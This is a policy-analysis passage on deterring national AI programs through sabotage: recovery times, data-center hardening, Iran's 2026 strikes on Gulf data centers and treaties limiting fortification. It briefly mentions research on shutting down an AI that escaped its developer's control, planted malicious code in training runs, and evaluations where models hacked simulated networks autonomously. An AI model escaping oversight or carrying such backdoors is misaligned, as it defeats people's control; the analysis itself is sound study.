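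The threat is most believable against a smaller country that faces the United States and China together. If either of those two broke the agreement, the other would have to lead the response against a nuclear-armed rival, much as it would without an agreement. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless members could remotely disable each other's chips. Scher and colleagues mention this option but leave it out of the draft.

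### Deterrence first or agreement first

Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to come first, followed by inspections and perhaps earlier red lines. They doubt that states would rush to accept inspections without threats, or that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

The history of nuclear arms control gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other for decades before they accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaty of 1991, which took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Governments may not have that much time with AI. Barnett argues that some changes, such as the spread of chips and the creation of models that can automate AI research, would be difficult or almost impossible to reverse, and that nobody knows where the point of no return is. If governments waited for threats to produce an agreement,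 it might be too late to enforce the early limits.

The two approaches could overlap. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the full restrictions later. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss red lines even while threatening sabotage.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Seventeen senators have requested a formal agreement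 on frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. None of these steps is a threat against a state that breaks a deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules that would apply to companies, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

Some proposals do involve pressure between states. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. This threat is meant to bring China into an agreement, whereas Article XII is meant to keep states from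 breaking one. Salib's proposal therefore follows the order that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, with pressure leading to agreement.

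## Whether sabotage defeats a program or only delays it

Salib's threat of throttling and the last resorts in Article XII would matter only if they delayed an AI program for long enough. No AI developer has publicly reported losing a major project to sabotage, so estimates of recovery time must rely on ordinary breakdowns, construction times and past attacks on nuclear programs.

### How long each part takes to recover

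Training runs usually recover fastest, because developers expect them to fail. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, but kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. Hidden damage causes longer delays, because the developers have to go back to an older checkpoint. If a saboteur spoils a run gradually and the engineers take three weeks to notice, they lose three weeks of training.

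If an attacker deletes a model's weights, the developer can restore them from a backup, which might take hours or days. If the attacker destroyed every copy, the developer would have to train the model again, which could take months. If the attacker only steals the weights, the developer has nothing to recover, since it still has its own copy.

Tampering could be harder to reverse. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unable to trust its models for sensitive military work. Restoring a backup would not help if nobody knew which backup was clean. A false claim could cause almost as long a delay as a real attack, since engineers would have to search for the sabotage either way. But they could still use a distrusted model for much of their ordinary research.

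Cutting off electricity may not even interrupt the work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, examines how American authorities could stop an AI that had escaped its developer's control. It reports that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connections. It ranks disconnecting data centers from the grid last among six possible responses because this is the least precise and the most costly.

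The Brown paper covers legal authority within the United States and concentrates on facilities that run models for users. A foreign saboteur would also have to contend with backup generators, but a site used only for training may have fewer of them, because a paused run can resume later. If an outage outlasted the generators' fuel, the chips would stop until someone repaired the damage, which could take days, or many months if the repair needed specialized equipment.

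An attacker might also misjudge how much damage it had done. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes a loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data center demand in Virginia. A data center that stops drawing power from the grid may have shut down or switched to its own supply, and the drop in demand looks the same from outside in either case.

Destroyed chips take longer to replace, unless the target can use chips it already has elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI held about 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the AI labs inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. More than half therefore belonged to other organizations or was used for other work, such as running cloud services and recommending content. A determined American government could order some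 owners to hand over their chips. Many of these chips would be in the wrong place or lack fast connections to one another, but moving a project to them would probably be faster than manufacturing replacements.

If the target had to build a new site, the four months that Finke gives for the fastest frontier data center would be optimistic, because it holds only if the chips are available. Recovery would take much longer if powerful states also blocked the supply of new chips, as Hendrycks and Khoja think they could.

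Experienced researchers take years to train, but a method rarely depends on one person for long because, as *Against racing to AGI* observes, talent still moves between leading labs and countries. Losing researchers matters less as AI takes over more of their work. In a full intelligence recursion, the target could lose human researchers without slowing the research much, but losing half its chips would leave it with about half as many AI researchers.

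### When a delay is long enough

A delay can defeat a bid for dominance if it gives a rival time to catch up. Suppose the target expects to build superintelligence in 12 months and its nearest rival expects to need 18. An attack that delays the target by four months still leaves it two months ahead, but a nine-month delay puts it three months behind. A target that foresees the longer delay has much less reason to start.

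In their 2025 article, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. The six-month delay in Delaney's later estimate would roughly cancel the American lead if China kept working and the United States did not slow China in return.

The target cannot know in advance how long a delay will be. If every length from zero to 12 months is equally likely, an attack has a 50% chance of erasing a six-month lead and a 75% chance of erasing a three-month lead. Pure denial required a 94% chance in the illustrative model, which an attack would reach only if the lead were about three weeks or less. Even this comparison overstates the deterrent effect of denial, because it assumes that finishing second is worth nothing to the target.

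Calendar time is also an imperfect measure of a lead. Delaney points out that finishing a week earlier would not automatically bring supremacy, since that depends on the gap in capabilities. If a recursion sped up research tenfold, a target that started it two months before its rival would make about 20 months of progress at the old pace before the rival started. A deterrer that cut the lead from six months to two might therefore still be far behind.

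Repeated attacks can eliminate a lead even when one attack cannot. If sabotage sets the target back four months every year, the target makes eight months of progress while an undisturbed rival makes 12. A six-month lead disappears in 18 months. But if both countries sabotage each other equally, both slow down and the lead remains six months.

The benefit of delay also depends on why the deterrer attacked. China might use the time to overtake the United States, but a country several years behind, such as Russia, would benefit only if it used the time to negotiate or strengthen its defenses. A deterrer that fears humans losing control of AI gains nothing if another country builds the same dangerous AI first. It benefits if researchers use the time to make AI safer or governments use it to reach an agreement.

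### Concentrated hardware and dispersed knowledge

Both sides accept that states can damage AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize the concentrated hardware that an attack could destroy, while critics such as Wildeford and Delaney focus on what the target could rebuild or move. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence is likely to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently, because algorithms and hardware can keep improving without any particular large site.

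This conclusion is compatible with more of MAIM than it may seem. Hendrycks and Khoja need deterrence to hold only for some years, and *Against racing to AGI* agrees that a temporary slowdown could be valuable. It is harder to say whether the prospect of a temporary slowdown would stop a government from pursuing its program. Abecassis doubts it, and unless the race is close, that doubt is well supported, because a government with a large lead could be delayed and still be ahead.

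Whether sabotage defeats a program or only delays it depends largely on how much of the target's hardware the attack can reach. Abecassis notes that AI chips vary in design and that different organizations operate them, so an attack that worked on one group of machines might fail on another. Operators who noticed the attack spreading could protect the remaining machines by switching them off. This would also stop the work, but only until the operators had fixed the problem.

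The record of cyberattacks gives the critics some support. *Against racing to AGI* notes that very damaging attacks have been rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities, and that well-resourced states seem to find it hard to cause severe, targeted damage. But states may have held back their best methods, so the record is weaker evidence of what they could do if they thought their survival was at stake.

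Delaney describes computing power as currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. But Delaney suggests a delay of years for only one attack, a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere that would damage electronics across the country. A government would be far less willing to order that than to spoil a training run, so the target may find the threat of a long delay the hardest to believe.

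A blocked supply chain could cause a long delay without such an attack, but it would not affect every country equally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's finding that China is more exposed than the United States to semiconductor supply chain disruptions. The United States can also refuse to sell chips without attacking anyone, while China would have trouble cutting off American supplies from Taiwan without using force and risking its own imports. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about fragile supply chains is therefore stronger when the United States is doing the deterring.

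Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants play governments and AI companies responding to advances in AI. The players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

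Abecassis acknowledges that this is a limited sample. In such exercises, the rules or the person running the game also determine how much damage an attack does, so the results may partly reflect the designers' assumptions about sabotage. The games are better evidence of what people in these roles choose to try. They support Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that states will sabotage rivals' programs, but give little support to the expectation that sabotage will stop those programs.

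### How far progress depends on the largest sites

Attacks can stop an AI program more easily if only a few enormous data centers can advance AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives a reason to doubt that only such data centers can. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

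Reaching 10²⁶ operations would still take a developer about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days, if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A site of that size is hard to miss, but it is much smaller than the largest ones. xAI's Colossus had around 200,000 chips in 2025. A developer that lost its biggest data center could therefore train a model of this kind at a smaller one.

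backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply by Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models and not necessarily the strongest. Nesov thinks those may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the next dangerous advance might still depend on a site that a deterrer could find, even if slightly older abilities did not.

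Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, which measures errors in predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, can produce such gains. Developers could therefore keep improving a saved model even if an attack prevented the next pretraining run.

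Better methods could make up for lost chips by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, but estimates of the yearly reduction differ. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year for pretraining, based on data from 2012 to 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, with later stages of training included, it estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts different tests of AI on a single scale, estimates about sixfold a year.

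A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the highest figures. These models used unusually large amounts of computing power for what they achieved, the reader argues, so later models could easily match them with far less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more skeptical. It attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to improvements in the core learning algorithm after the adoption of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, though it counts some other sources of progress separately.

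The table applies each rate to a target that has lost some of its chips and cannot replace them. It shows how long the target would have to wait before its remaining chips could train a model as capable as the best one it could have trained before the attack in a run of the same length.

| Yearly reduction in computing power needed | Wait after losing half the chips | Wait after losing nine-tenths |
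|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 32 months | 105 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6 times | 5 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

At the middle rate, even an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the target's chips would delay it by only about 15 months. However, rivals that learned the methods that let the target recover would benefit from them too. After those 15 months, the target would have regained its old abilities but not its position relative to those rivals. If the deterrer kept all its chips, it could still train models with ten times as much computing power as the target.

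Algorithmic progress weakens denial most when the deterrer fears a loss of control, because the danger comes from what the AI can do, regardless of who else has one. A deterrer that fears domination can let the target rebuild as long as the target stays behind, but it still has to worry that the target will discover a much better method and keep it secret.

Running costs are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

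If that decline came entirely from needing fewer chips, a target that lost 90% of its chips could run as much AI of the same quality as before after about 11 months. In practice it would probably take longer, because some of the decline reflects cheaper chips, and Roodman and Bye suggest that competition also brings prices down after an early premium. Neither helps a target that cannot buy more chips. The decline also slows, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% a quarter two years later.

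These estimates concern abilities that some AI already has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the improvement in running costs to distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one. Someone has to train the large model first, so if attacks kept every country from training larger models, distillation would eventually yield smaller gains, although it could still spread abilities that existed before the attacks.

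Researchers also need chips to run the experiments that help them find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in a model of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and the model implies that if growth in computing power slowed, growth in time horizons would slow in proportion. If the model is right, destroying chips would reduce future algorithmic progress as well as the size of the next training run.

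Their model assumes that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone cannot happen, yet that is what a deterrer most fears from a recursion. The model therefore cannot show that destroying chips would slow such an explosion. But a recursion would still need chips, both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

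### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, and France withdrew from talks about reconstruction in 1984. Defenders of the raid argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a nuclear weapon by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Skeptics reply that international inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to use the reactor for a weapons program.

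The raid may also have made Iraq try harder. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the program using Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons program. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability others have questioned, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid. Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was a slower and more difficult route, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a weapon, before war and inspections ended the program.

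Osirak thus supports both readings. Israel permanently closed off one route to a bomb, because Iraq could not replace the reactor without foreign help, but Iraq found another route. In the illustrative model's terms, the attack lowered the program's immediate chance of success and may have raised the value Saddam Hussein placed on succeeding. A government that lost a data center to sabotage might likewise turn a commercial AI industry into a national project.

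Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In 2012, the *New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials believed the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted this, noting that Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. The percentage of centrifuges destroyed may understate the delay, because engineers who do not know why their machines are failing can also lose time investigating.

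Estimates of the damage from the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 varied even more. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. In July, the Pentagon put it at one to two years. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought it could resume some enrichment within months.

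Some of these estimates are compatible, because a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds everything it lost. Inspectors also could not verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the closest nuclear equivalent of a saved checkpoint. The attackers had extensive intelligence and control of the air, yet they could not agree on whether they had gained months or years. A deterrer that sabotaged a hidden training run would probably know even less about how long it had delayed the program.

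Delay is a stronger threat against an AI program than it was against the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programs. Neither Iraq nor Iran was racing a rival to build the first bomb, so a two-year setback only postponed the danger. The same setback could make an AI program lose its whole lead. Destroyed equipment may also be harder to replace, because few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, whereas Iran could make its own centrifuges.

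Other differences favor the target. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Uranium is also heavy, hazardous and slow to produce, whereas an AI developer can copy a model's weights to another site before an attack. Finally, the countries that Israel and the United States attacked had no nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States could attack Iran again in 2025, some 15 years after Stuxnet, but a deterrer that had to keep attacking the United States or China to prolong a delay would run a much greater risk each time.

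## How hardening changes each threat

A target that expects repeated attacks has good reason to harden its program. Hardening is anything the target does to help the program survive, such as burying, spreading out, guarding or hiding its data centers, or backing up their contents. This weakens a threat of denial in two ways. The target has more hope that its program will survive an attack, and the deterrer has less reason to launch one that will probably fail. But hardening doesn't protect the target's exports or ports, so the deterrer can still threaten the same sanctions.

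In the illustrative model, d is the chance that an attack works. If the target goes ahead and the deterrer attacks, the target's expected payoff is 80(1 − d) − 5. The deterrer's expected payoff from attacking is 80d − 20, and it does nothing if that figure is negative. The table shows what happens as hardening lowers d.

| Chance that an attack works | Value of attacking to the deterrer | Target's expected gain from going ahead | Result |
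|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 56 | −1 | Target holds back |
| 90% | 52 | 3 | Target goes ahead, deterrer attacks |
| 60% | 28 | 27 | Target goes ahead, deterrer attacks |
| 30% | 4 | 51 | Target goes ahead, deterrer attacks |
| 20% | −4 | 75 | Target goes ahead, deterrer does nothing |

Even slight hardening can be dangerous. When the chance that an attack would disable the project falls from 95% to 90%, the target's prospects become just good enough for it to go ahead. The deterrer still has almost as much reason to attack as before, so deterrence fails and it attacks. Only much heavier hardening prevents the attack. At 20%, attacking is no longer worthwhile for the deterrer, so the target expects a payoff of 75, compared with 59 if it were attacked.

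A deterrer that was certain to impose an outside cost could restore deterrence by making that cost at least as large as the target's expected gain. The cost would have to be at least 3 if the deterrer's attack works 90% of the time, 27 at 60% and 75 at 20%. Hardening therefore means that the deterrer needs heavier sanctions, although a given sanction hurts the target as much as before.

The target can harden itself against punishment too, by stockpiling imports, finding other buyers for its exports or defending its cities. This is much harder than protecting an AI program, because a country has far more to protect than its data centers.

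### Burying and defending data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. The alternative is to build underground, which they expect to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years. It would also raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest computer underground would be a difficult engineering problem, and expanding the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively hard.

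The delay from building underground may matter more than the cost. A country with a six-month lead would be more likely to lose it by waiting several years for a bunker than through most kinds of sabotage. Building underground therefore suits a state that can keep training above ground in the meantime, or one that expects a long race.

The expense of hardening helps the deterrer at first. If a bunker raised the target's cost of trying from 5 to 20, the chance of failure needed to deter the target would fall from 94% to 75%. Once the target has paid for the bunker, that money no longer gives it a reason to stop.

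Even a buried data center needs power from outside and a way to get rid of heat. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines usually stand in the open, where an attacker can disable them without hitting the server halls. Burial would protect the chips, but an attack on the cooling units would still stop the work until someone repaired them.

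Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. Israeli aircraft could reach the site but could not carry bombs heavy enough to threaten the underground halls. In June 2025, American bombers attacked it with 30,000-pound bombs that no other country could deliver. Burying an AI project might similarly protect it from weaker rivals but leave it exposed to the strongest.

Air defenses work better against drones than against the fastest missiles, and they protect only the area nearby. A government that moves interceptors from a refinery to a data center therefore makes its AI program harder to disable but leaves its economy more vulnerable.

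### Spreading out and hiding the work

Training normally requires chips to exchange results every few seconds, so developers prefer to keep them close together, but they can now also link distant sites. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training across several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected a new site near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that both could work on the same training jobs.

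Other methods reduce how often the sites have to communicate. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. Eight groups trained this way matched a fully synchronized run while exchanging 500 times less data. In 2024 a startup, Prime Intellect, used a related method to train a 10-billion-parameter model, tiny by frontier standards, on machines on three continents. The evidence is stronger for linking a few very large sites, which are visible to satellites, than for replacing them with many small ones.

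Dispersal helps more when the target can lose more sites and still continue the project. Suppose the target has five equal sites, the deterrer attacks all of them, and each attack has an independent 80% chance of working. If the whole project were at a single site, an attack on it would also have an 80% chance of working.

| Sites that must survive for the program to continue | Chance that the attack stops the program |
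|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 99% |

Dispersal helps a target a lot if it has plenty of spare chips. But a target that needs nearly all its chips to stay ahead is worse off than it was with one site, because losing any two sites would stop it. Even so, the deterrer has to find and hit five sites instead of one. That is a larger act of war, so the deterrer may be less willing to attack.

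Dispersal also gives little protection against some cyberattacks. Linked sites share software and repeatedly combine their results, so corruption in one site's training can spread to the others. More sites also require more cables and employees, which attackers could target.

Hiding a site protects it only until someone finds it, and it makes mistaken attacks more likely. *Against racing to AGI* describes a deterrer that fires missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there. The rival may have contributed to the mistake by starting to conceal its work. A target that conceals everything also loses the chance to prove that a suspected site is harmless. It might do better to reveal that it has a backup site but not where it is.

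### Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In 2026, a state deliberately attacked commercial data centers from the air for the first time. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against neighboring countries that host American forces. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

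Amazon's public estimates of the damage grew worse. In status messages copied by the outage tracker Pingoru (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026), Amazon first described a local power problem in Bahrain and expected repairs to take at least a day. By March 3 it had reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Two of the three zones in the UAE (each made up of one or more data centers with their own power supply) were badly impaired.

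On April 30 Amazon said restoration would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Iran then attacked the Bahrain site again on July 21. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article, reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers by early August, including one in Iran that American forces hit.

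On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised news about its services "in the coming months."

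The losses show that copies need to be farther apart than the zones of a single Amazon region. Amazon builds those zones within about 100 kilometers of one another so that data can move between them quickly. Keeping copies in several zones protects customers from a fire or a power cut at one site. But InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what these services could withstand. Customers with copies on another continent could keep operating.

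Iran also threatened a site built specifically for AI. In April its armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The $30 billion, 1-gigawatt computing cluster is under construction in Abu Dhabi as the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Secrecy was a weak defense for a project of that size. The video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that two people familiar with the matter confirmed the site's previously undisclosed location near Al Dhafra Air Base.

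The UAE has been revising the plan, according to Reuters. It had intended to put the whole campus on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, but Reuters's sources now expect a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably also blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling. The first phase would continue with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

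In deterrence terms, these attacks were mostly punishment, even though the targets were data centers, and none was an attempt to stop an AI program. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the data centers it hit in March. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on Gulf states and American companies, learn what the sites were for and disrupt daily life.

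The threat to Stargate UAE appears to have changed the campus's design without persuading the UAE to abandon it, as critics of denial would expect from a government that badly wants AI. Dispersing facilities within the UAE would offer limited protection because the whole country is close to Iran. The redesign would also do little to reduce the wider costs. Egypt Independent reports that insurance for data centers has become much more expensive and that some insurers refuse to cover certain risks. Even if the servers are deep underground, Iran can keep frightening investors by attacking refineries and hotels.

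The success of the strikes is weaker evidence of what would happen in a conflict between the United States and China. The Gulf sites were within easy reach of cheap drones, and the war had already begun. A data center deep inside either country would be much harder to reach, and the deterrer would have to start the fighting.

### Keeping out hackers and insiders

Security against intruders costs much less than a bunker, and developers can improve it while they train models. In 2024 RAND researchers defined five levels of security for model weights, ranging from one that stops amateurs to one that should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The researchers concluded that no developer could yet reach the highest level, and that reaching it would probably require help from governments.

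In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections designed to stop criminals and most other attackers, but explicitly not the most sophisticated state operations and insiders. The protections may have improved since, but they indicate how far a leading developer then was from being able to resist a determined state.

Protections against theft only partly protect against sabotage. For example, Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal because they are so large. This limit does not hinder an intruder who only wants to spoil a training run, since that does not require taking data out.

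Insiders are harder to exclude because the project needs them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large share of the top researchers in an American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals. Excluding them would slow the research and treat many loyal people as suspects, and it would not stop a rival from bribing or blackmailing someone else. Strict controls on what employees can see and change offer better protection, but they also slow the work.

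### Whether AI helps the intruder or the defender

AI has become much better at breaking into networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had stronger security than the small one that an AI first defeated in April, and the institute had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

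The conditions favored the intruder. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter little here, because a government could use its own model without any. The lack of a security team matters more, because a saboteur usually has to stay inside a network long enough to find the right system and damage it, and a major AI project would have people and software looking for intruders.

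Tests on real software and hardware also show some limits to AI hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hacking challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated Elite. A well-protected AI project would presumably resemble the Elite challenges more than the others.

AI has helped defenders as well. Software makers are using it to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But in September an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This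 seems plausible, since a company that lets an AI change its systems has to worry about breaking them, while an attacker does not.

By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of which exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The evidence so far suggests that AI helps intruders more against ordinary organizations that neglect basic security, but it is a much weaker guide to attacks on an AI project that a state has decided to protect.

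*Against racing to AGI* suggests that such a project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own security flaws, until even a well-funded government would struggle to break in. The leading project would also have the best AI for this work. If that advantage grew along with its lead, cyberattacks would become less effective just as the project approached superintelligence and the deterrer most wanted them to work. The project would still depend on power companies, equipment suppliers and other outsiders whose security might be worse.

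### Why hardening can invite an early attack

Hardening takes time, and a rival may notice it before it is finished. Suppose the target begins work that will cut an attack's chance of success from 60% to 20%. A strike is worth 28 to the deterrer now but will be worth −4 once the work is complete, so a deterrer that might ever want to attack has to do it before then.

Hardening also makes it riskier to negotiate first. If the target were not hardening, the deterrer could try talks and attack later if they failed. Once hardening has begun, the deterrer expects to lose 80 if it waits and the talks fail, because attacking will no longer be worthwhile. If it attacks now, it expects to lose 52, made up of 20 for the attack and 32 for the chance that the program survives and succeeds. Waiting is therefore better only if the talks have more than a 35% chance of removing the danger.

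Bunkers give an attacker the most time to act before the hardening is finished, because they take years to build and are hard to conceal. A software fix might take hours and leave the attacker no time to react, so a target that wants to avoid provoking an attack has a reason to start with computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that mere rumors of hardening could make a state fear that its rival was about to become invulnerable, so even a false report can cause trouble.

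In 2011 and 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity," with enough of its nuclear program underground, at sites such as Fordow, that an Israeli attack would achieve little. Israel did not attack at the time. The United States, which had heavier bombs and could wait longer, urged it to hold back. Governments can thus resist the temptation to attack before a program is hardened, particularly if a stronger partner can still act later.

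Hardening puts less time pressure on a deterrer that threatens punishment. Sanctions will hurt as much after the bunker is finished, unless the target has used the time to find other trading partners. A deterrer that relies on sanctions still has to act before the program succeeds, but it does not have to act before the bunker is finished.

### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

To avoid this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals agree not to fortify their data centers. They compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two sites each, later reduced to one, against long-range missiles. Its supporters feared that a country with good missile defenses might feel safe enough to strike first, and that its rival might strike before the defenses were ready.

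A similar ban on underground data centers would be fairly easy to check, because satellites can see large excavations and the work takes years. The two countries would also give up little if both already considered bunkers too slow and expensive. An agreement to limit computer security would be much harder to reach, because satellites cannot detect software fixes and the protections that block a rival's sabotage also guard against theft. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors.

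The ABM Treaty eventually ran into a similar problem. By limiting defenses against each other, the two countries also limited their protection against everyone else. When the United States withdrew in 2002, it said it needed to defend itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue states." An AI agreement between the United States and China would face this pressure from the start, since many groups would like to steal an advanced model. American companies building in the Gulf would also want protection from Iran.

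States might try to agree on security that stops criminals but not other states. RAND's security levels suggest that there is a range of security that does this. The range is probably shrinking, because cheap AI gives criminals abilities that once belonged mainly to governments, and developers will have to raise their security to stop them.

If rivals signed a treaty that banned only bunkers, and computer security kept improving, the deterrer might be left with only missiles, a danger that Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise in *Against racing to AGI*. The treaty would then preserve the kind of attack that Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to avoid.

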